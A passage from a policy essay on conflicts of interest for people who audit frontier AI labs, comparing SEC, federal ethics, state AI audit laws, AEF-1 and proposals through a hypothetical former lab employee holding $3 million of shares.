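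This was a game between strangers for small sums, and later experiments have tested when the effect holds. In 2011, Cain and colleagues tested both of their explanations and reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* that each could lead advisers to give more biased advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave the advisers reputations to protect. They warn that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and think it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

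Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps, or that its bad effects shrink when advisers get feedback or face sanctions. Cain and Banker (2020) reviewed this disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and argued that the encouraging experiments often made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. Listeners easily reject a known liar, but a doctor who takes a drug company's money usually believes her own advice. Cain helped discover the result he was defending, so he has an interest in this debate too, but the argument is good. It also applies to AI evaluators, who are much more likely to be sincere than lying.

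Asking people to promise that they are sincere therefore doesn't help much. American stock analysts have to certify that their published reports reflect their own views, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts*. An analyst who hopes to work for a company he covers could sign this truthfully even if that hope has made his opinion of the company more favourable.

Members of the public may struggle to know what to do with a disclosure. If Owen discloses in a report on his old lab that he owns $3 million of its shares, a reader can't tell whether to treat "low risk" as "medium risk" or accept it as written. There may be no second report on the same model to compare with his.

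A disclosure is more useful to someone who can check the work. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) tried to use their disclosure this way in *AI Security Priorities*. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to frontier labs, and two of the three co-founded the company and own part of it. The paper recommends new protocols for auditing AI companies, which could bring Irregular more business. RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, gave independent reviewers the full conflict statement before they read the paper, and asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the authors who had a conflict.

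The paper cites research showing that reviewers scrutinise a paper's methods more closely if they know about its conflicts. It doesn't show that disclosure worked in this case, but the reviewers at least had a specific question to answer and could demand changes. An evaluator could likewise tell whoever checks Owen's results about his shares.

### What carries over to former AI researchers

The studies of analysts, examiners and SEC lawyers are about people who hadn't yet joined the companies concerned, whereas a former AI researcher has already left her lab. Their findings apply to her mainly if she might go back, and most strongly once she and the lab are discussing a job, since both the analysts and the examiners seem to have favoured particular employers.

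The audit-committee study fits Tessa's past employment much better, but the people it covers no longer had money in their old employer. Under American rules, a former partner can't join the committee until a cooling-off period has passed and he has cut his financial ties with the firm. The study's encouraging results therefore can't be used to predict how Tessa would behave while she still has $800,000 of shares in her old lab. If anything, they support letting her assess the lab after she has sold the shares.

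None of the studies above measured the effect of keeping shares in a former employer. The sponsorship research covers money paid for the work, whereas Tessa earned her shares before she became an evaluator. But she could still lose money if she writes a harsh report, so the absence of shareholders from these studies doesn't show that shares have no effect.

The committees also had a different job from most AI evaluators. They and the auditor both wanted accurate accounts and worked together towards them, and a former partner's knowledge of the audit firm helped. But these committees were more reluctant than others to dismiss the auditor. If former AI researchers behave in the same way, they will be good at finding evidence in their old lab but less reliable at deciding whether its model is too dangerous to release. This would favour the mixed teams that Miles Brundage has proposed, as long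 as someone else makes the final judgement.

An AI evaluator's mistakes are also harder to discover than those of a rating agency or an auditor. Moody's revised its ratings as borrowers ran into trouble, and companies corrected their accounts. A model that an evaluator has called safe may cause no harm for years because it is safe, because the lab added a safeguard after the test, or because nobody has yet tried to misuse it. Labs also replace their models so quickly that an evaluator's mistake may never be discovered.

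METR's 22 listed assessments are also too few to reveal an effect as small as the one in the audit-committee study. Suppose former employees of the labs had worked on 11 of them, and that ties had the same effect as in that study, with serious errors in 13% of those assessments and 16% of the others. We would expect about 1.4 assessments with serious errors in the first group and 1.8 in the second, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. A harmful effect of the same size would be just as hard to detect.

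An experiment could avoid this problem. Researchers could give the same set of a lab's test records to 60 evaluators, half of them former employees of that lab, and ask each one how dangerous the tested model is. They could tell only half of each group which lab the records came from. If the former employees were more lenient only when they knew the model was their old lab's, loyalty or money would be a better explanation than expertise. The records would be hard to disguise, since people who used to write them might quickly recognise their old lab's style.

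## Which ties must be disclosed, and which should disqualify?

American financial auditors can't own any shares in a company they audit. The rules for people who assess AI labs are looser, and most are voluntary or still proposals.

A rule can require someone to disclose a tie, stand aside from a decision, sell shares, wait out a cooling-off period or stay off the work entirely. Different rules would require different things of Owen, the auditor from the first section. Suppose he left his old lab eight months ago and still owns $3 million of its shares, because the lab is private and hasn't held a tender offer since he left. His employer now asks him to lead the lab's annual audit.

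### Financial auditors

Under SEC rules, an accounting firm isn't independent if anyone on the audit team directly owns any shares in the client, however few. The rule also covers the auditors' spouses and dependants, the audit team's supervisors, and the other partners in the lead partner's office.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of listed companies, has a similar rule. Under its *ET Section 100*, any direct or material indirect financial interest in the client impairs an auditor's independence. The rule also covers an auditor who has committed to acquire such an interest, which might include a former employee still waiting for promised shares. It applies too when an auditor is a trustee who makes investment decisions for a trust that owns the client's shares, although the money isn't hers.

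Telling the client about the shares doesn't help. The PCAOB's *EI 1000, Integrity and Objectivity*, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, lets a firm go ahead despite some conflicts if it believes it can be objective, discloses the relationship and gets approval from the client's audit committee. But disclosure and approval can't cure a breach of the independence rules.

The one-year cooling-off rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or head of accounting worked on its audit for that firm in the year before the new audit began. A similar rule for AI might stop an evaluator from testing a lab for up to a year after the lab hired one of the evaluator's testers as head of safety. It wouldn't cover a move into a less senior job, such as Mikita Balesni's from Apollo to a research post at OpenAI.

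Owen moved from the company to the auditor. The SEC's rule for that case would bar him from taking part in, or influencing, an audit of any period in which he worked for the client. If the audit covers the past 12 months, he would be barred because he was still at the lab for the first four. Four months from now, he could join an audit of the preceding year, provided he had sold his shares.

That test suits company accounts, because a financial year ends on a known date, but AI labs keep using old work. If Owen designed a test for hacking ability and the lab still relies on it three years from now, he would be checking his own work even in an audit of that year. A rule for AI audits should therefore keep him off any part of the audit that covers something he built, for as long as the lab uses it.

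### US officials

Federal ethics law treats shares and former jobs separately. If Owen worked for a government body that tests models, a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, would bar him from taking a substantial part in assessing a company whose shares he owned, if the assessment could directly affect their value. Officials can generally disregard holdings of up to $15,000 when a matter concerns particular companies, but only if the securities are publicly traded, so even $5,000 of stock in a private lab would not be exempt.

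The statute also covers the financial interests of an official's spouse and minor children, of any organisation he serves as a director, and of any employer he is negotiating with for a job. Owen would have to stand aside as soon as he and the lab began discussing his return, even if he had sold every share.

An official who must sell shares can apply for a certificate that postpones capital gains tax if he reinvests in government bonds or diversified funds. Private evaluators don't get this relief, and Congress could reasonably extend it to AI auditors. Owen's agency could also waive the ban in writing if it decided that his interest was too small to affect his work, but that would be hard to argue when his shares are worth 15 years of pay in his profession.

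Under a separate regulation, an official should stay out of matters in which a former employer is a party for a year after leaving it, if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question his impartiality. Owen has four months of that year left. His agency can let him work on the lab's matters sooner if its need for him outweighs the doubts about his impartiality, and it may consider how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. If the lab had paid him a special bonus of more than $10,000 after learning that he was going into government, he would have to wait two years.

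Both rules are relevant to Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) in April 2024. He had left OpenAI about three years earlier, so the one-year rule no longer kept him away from its models. The rule did apply to the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit he had founded and just left. It might not have covered METR, which had split off from the Alignment Research Center only four months before his appointment. It is unclear whether he owned any OpenAI shares when he joined the government.

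Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 created a new tie. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and if section 208 covers his government post, the foundation's financial interests count as his own. He would then be legally required to stay out of OpenAI matters, as he has promised to do.

He has also agreed to stay out of all model evaluations. This makes sense, because a bad result for Anthropic could help OpenAI. But it means a government body that exists largely to evaluate models can't use one of the field's best-known experts for that work. The government would have kept his help if he had turned down the board seat.

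### State laws on AI audits

From 2028, the Illinois law SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state designate "independent verification organisations", outside bodies that check whether AI systems meet set criteria. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, but developers don't have to hire a designated organisation. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

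It is unclear whether any of the three laws bans auditors from owning a lab's shares or makes recent employees wait before auditing it. This matters most in Illinois, where labs will have to commission audits. Owen could lead the audit and keep his $3 million if "independent" means only that the auditor belongs to a separate organisation, but he couldn't work on it at all if the word means the same as in accounting.

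Many of the American bills on AI audits acknowledge that the field lacks standards and rely on existing guidance instead. This could give a voluntary standard legal force, so its wording on shares may matter more than its present status suggests.

Other bills would go further. Ohio's HB 628 would offer a voluntary licence to organisations that can show they are independent of the AI industry. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in July 2026, licensed organisations would assess the largest developers every six months.

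The European Union also requires independence but hasn't settled every detail. Its code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a European body to set standards for model tests. Under one version of the plan, the EU's AI Act would require the body's members to be independent of industry. The body would also vet evaluators and review them periodically, so someone outside Owen's organisation could check what he had declared.

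### The AEF-1 standard

The closest thing AI evaluators have to a professional code is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. It covers evaluators' access to models, conflicts of interest, freedom to choose methods, openness about results and protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard and has published how it applies each part.

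Under AEF-1, an evaluator may take a lab's money, but the payment can't depend on the result. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the lab. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no payment for other assessments, and states in every public report whether it received funding. A lab can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information before publication, but not unfavourable findings.

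The standard is stricter about individuals. *Key Institutional Considerations* says that anyone who owns direct equity in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does, should not work on the evaluation. Owen therefore couldn't work on the audit at all, even to score answers. But he could lead an audit of his old lab's main rival if he disclosed his shares, even though a bad result for the rival might raise their value.

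It is unclear whether AEF-1 also requires recent employees to wait. Organisations adopt it voluntarily, so readers mostly have to trust an evaluator that claims to follow it.

### Proposals for stricter or more flexible rules

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is more lenient than AEF-1 about shares. It would bar a lead auditor from owning direct equity in the audited company and require them to disclose any indirect interest. Everyone else on the audit could keep their shares if they disclosed them. Miles Brundage and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, are among the many authors, so the rules could apply to some of the people who wrote them. That is a reason to read the lenient parts carefully, but former staff also know better than most people how hard it is to sell private shares.

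The proposal includes cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors in either direction, but doesn't specify their length. If a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. The auditor would have to justify and prominently disclose any such departure from normal practice. Owen could then help the team find what it needed in the lab's test records while someone else interpreted them.

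A lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. Brundage and his co-authors acknowledge this risk but say it could arise under any rules. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives lead auditors a reason to check what the subcontractor tells them, but they also need enough expertise to do it.

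Shares held through a fund are one of the harder cases left open. Suppose Owen's old lab had gone public, and he had sold his $3 million stake but kept $200,000 in an index fund with 2% of its money in the lab. His indirect interest would be $4,000. If a damning report took 5% off the share price, he would lose $200, compared with $150,000 on his original shares. Disclosure seems enough for an interest that small.

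Evaluators can also depend too heavily on one client. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An AI evaluator whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least seven to stay under 15% and at least eleven to stay under 10%, but there aren't many frontier labs. According to the proposal, AI may need a higher limit. An evaluator could also take on work outside frontier AI.

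*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) treats an evaluator's independence as something to settle before an assessment starts, along with access, security and legal protection. It suggests contractual cooling-off periods to protect the lab's secrets, not to secure that independence. Such a clause might stop an evaluator from going straight to a competitor after seeing how the lab trains its models.

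A ban on joining any lab for a year would also give evaluators less reason to please a future employer. But if the ban covered only the lab's competitors, the lab under assessment could still hire an evaluator the day after his report came out. An evaluation organization that wants to protect its independence should insist that the ban also cover the lab it is assessing.

*Key Institutional Considerations* (November 2026) focuses on who chooses and pays the evaluator. One body would decide which organisations qualify, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees, assign the work and pay for it. A lab couldn't pick Owen's employer in the hope of a lenient report, or drop it after a harsh one. Evaluators also couldn't sell advice to the companies they assess.

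This arrangement wouldn't affect Owen's shares, so the proposal keeps AEF-1's rule on equity. It wouldn't change his beliefs either. The paper cites research describing evaluators and lab employees as sharing social networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI risk, and acknowledges that nobody yet has a good way to measure political or ideological conflicts. An evaluator can ask Owen to sell his shares, but it can only balance his opinions by putting him on a team with people who disagree.

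### Disclosure in research papers

Research journals mostly rely on disclosure. Many medical journals ask authors to list relevant financial relationships, including shares, from the past 36 months. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to declare funding and competing interests in the final version of a paper.

The Association for Information Systems (2026), an academic society, tells members in its code to be forthright about anything that might create a real or perceived conflict of interest. In its guidance for journals, the association accepts that some conflicts are understandable but asks people to keep trying to eliminate them.

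Many evaluations of AI models never go through a journal or conference. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it reviewed left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access. It proposed a standard summary with a place for each. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), also includes potential conflicts of interest in the minimum information evaluators should share.

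The July 2026 security agenda by Gekker and colleagues has an unusually full disclosure statement, which names the authors with commercial interests and matches those interests to particular recommendations. Three authors are from Irregular, and the statement says the company could gain from proposals for new testing specifications, public–private partnerships and wider security standards. It also links Everett Smith's interests to the chapter on governing agents, because he co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring them.

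The statement also describes where those interests could have affected the work. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop, and reviewed sections written by others. RAND required its reviewers to disclose their own relationships, and according to the statement, none of them had a financial interest in an organisation the recommendations could affect. The reviewers also had to judge whether each recommendation was proportionate to the evidence.

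The agenda's statement covers current jobs and company stakes but not previous employers or shares kept from them, so readers can't tell from it whether any author still has ties to a lab they used to work for.

If Owen co-wrote a paper about his old lab's safety tests, a useful disclosure would give the dates he worked there, what he built, the approximate value of his shares and when he could next sell them. It would also list any shares in rival labs, paid advisory work and talks about a new job. Disclosing only that "the author previously worked in industry" would leave out almost everything a reviewer needs.

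### Owen's audit under each rule

The table applies the rules to Owen as he is now, eight months after leaving and still holding all his shares. It treats financial and government rules as if they covered his audit.

| Rule | Force | His $3 million of shares | His old job |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC auditor rules | Binding on auditors of listed companies | No part in the audit | No part in auditing any period when he worked there |
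| US federal ethics law | Binding on officials | Recusal until he sells, unless he gets a waiver | Usually recusal for four more months |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits compulsory from 2028 | Audit must be "independent"; detail unclear | Unclear |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary | Recusal | Disclosure; any waiting period unclear |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposal | Can't lead; may assist if he discloses them | Cooling-off period of no set length |
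| *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | Proposal | Terms on independence agreed in advance | No blanket exclusion |
| Medical journals | Condition of publication | Disclosure | Disclosure |

Every rule here that clearly settles who may conduct an audit bars Owen from leading this one while he owns the shares. That seems right, because he would have so much discretion over the result. AEF-1 is also right to keep him from scoring answers, because a scorer has some of the same discretion. But he could explain to the team how the lab stores its records without deciding anything.

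Owen's old job is a weaker reason to exclude him. The former audit partners whose companies had fewer accounting errors had cut their financial ties with their old firm and waited before joining the audit committee. He would be in a similar position if he waited a year, then disclosed the tie, and someone else checked any work he had left behind at the lab. A paid advisory role or talks about returning should disqualify him for as long as they last.

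How long Owen is excluded may depend on the lab. Suppose it holds one tender offer a year and lets each person sell a fifth of their original holding. Owen would need five offers to sell everything, so a ban on owning shares would keep him off the audit for more than four years, and longer if the lab cancelled an offer. A lab that wanted credible audits could prevent this delay by letting former employees who become evaluators sell all their shares at the next opportunity.

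### Would strict rules exclude most qualified people?

*Key Institutional Considerations* describes a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with the labs' own staff. Brundage and his co-authors worry that excluding everyone who owns equity in a frontier lab would leave too few auditors.

But a rule can be strict about one lab without excluding people from the whole field. Suppose 100 people are qualified to lead an audit, and 60 of them used to work at one of three labs, with 20 from each. Half of each group still own shares in their old lab. The number left to audit any one of the three labs depends on whom the rule excludes:

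- If it excludes all former lab staff, 40 people remain.
- If it excludes only people who own shares in the lab under audit, 90 remain.
- If it also makes recent leavers wait a year, and four of those who have sold their shares left that recently, 86 remain.
- If it excludes owners of rivals' shares as well, 66 remain.

These numbers are invented, and the real pool is probably much smaller. Someone who had worked at two labs might also own shares in both. But barring only people with ties to the lab under audit would still exclude far fewer people than barring everyone who had ever worked at any AI lab.

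Only the people who make the judgements need to meet the strictest conditions. Auditing eight labs every year would require at most eight lead auditors, each without shares in the lab they audit. An audit team could still interview Owen, just as it would interview current staff. He would need the lab's permission to discuss confidential matters, and a lab that had agreed to a thorough audit would have little excuse for refusing.

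In the meantime, Owen could audit another lab, design tests or train colleagues, as long as he disclosed his ties. His employer would lose his help on one assignment, which is a much smaller loss than not hiring him at all.

The objection is strongest for small evaluators and for very specialised work. If an organisation has five staff and four of them came from the same lab, even a narrow rule could stop it from testing that lab. Similarly, only a few people may be able to judge a particular safeguard, and they may all own shares in the company that built it. The evaluator could then make an exception, but it should publish the reason, limit the person to the task that only they can do, and have someone without ties make the final judgement.

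Training would reduce the need for exceptions. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes certifying evaluators and testing their skills, sometimes with simulated cases hidden among their real ones. People from cybersecurity, medicine or accounting could then show their competence without having worked at a lab. Until there are enough of them, each exception should have an end date. An exception that a five-person evaluation organization needs in 2026 might be hard to justify after 2028, when the Illinois law will give larger firms a steady reason to train auditors.
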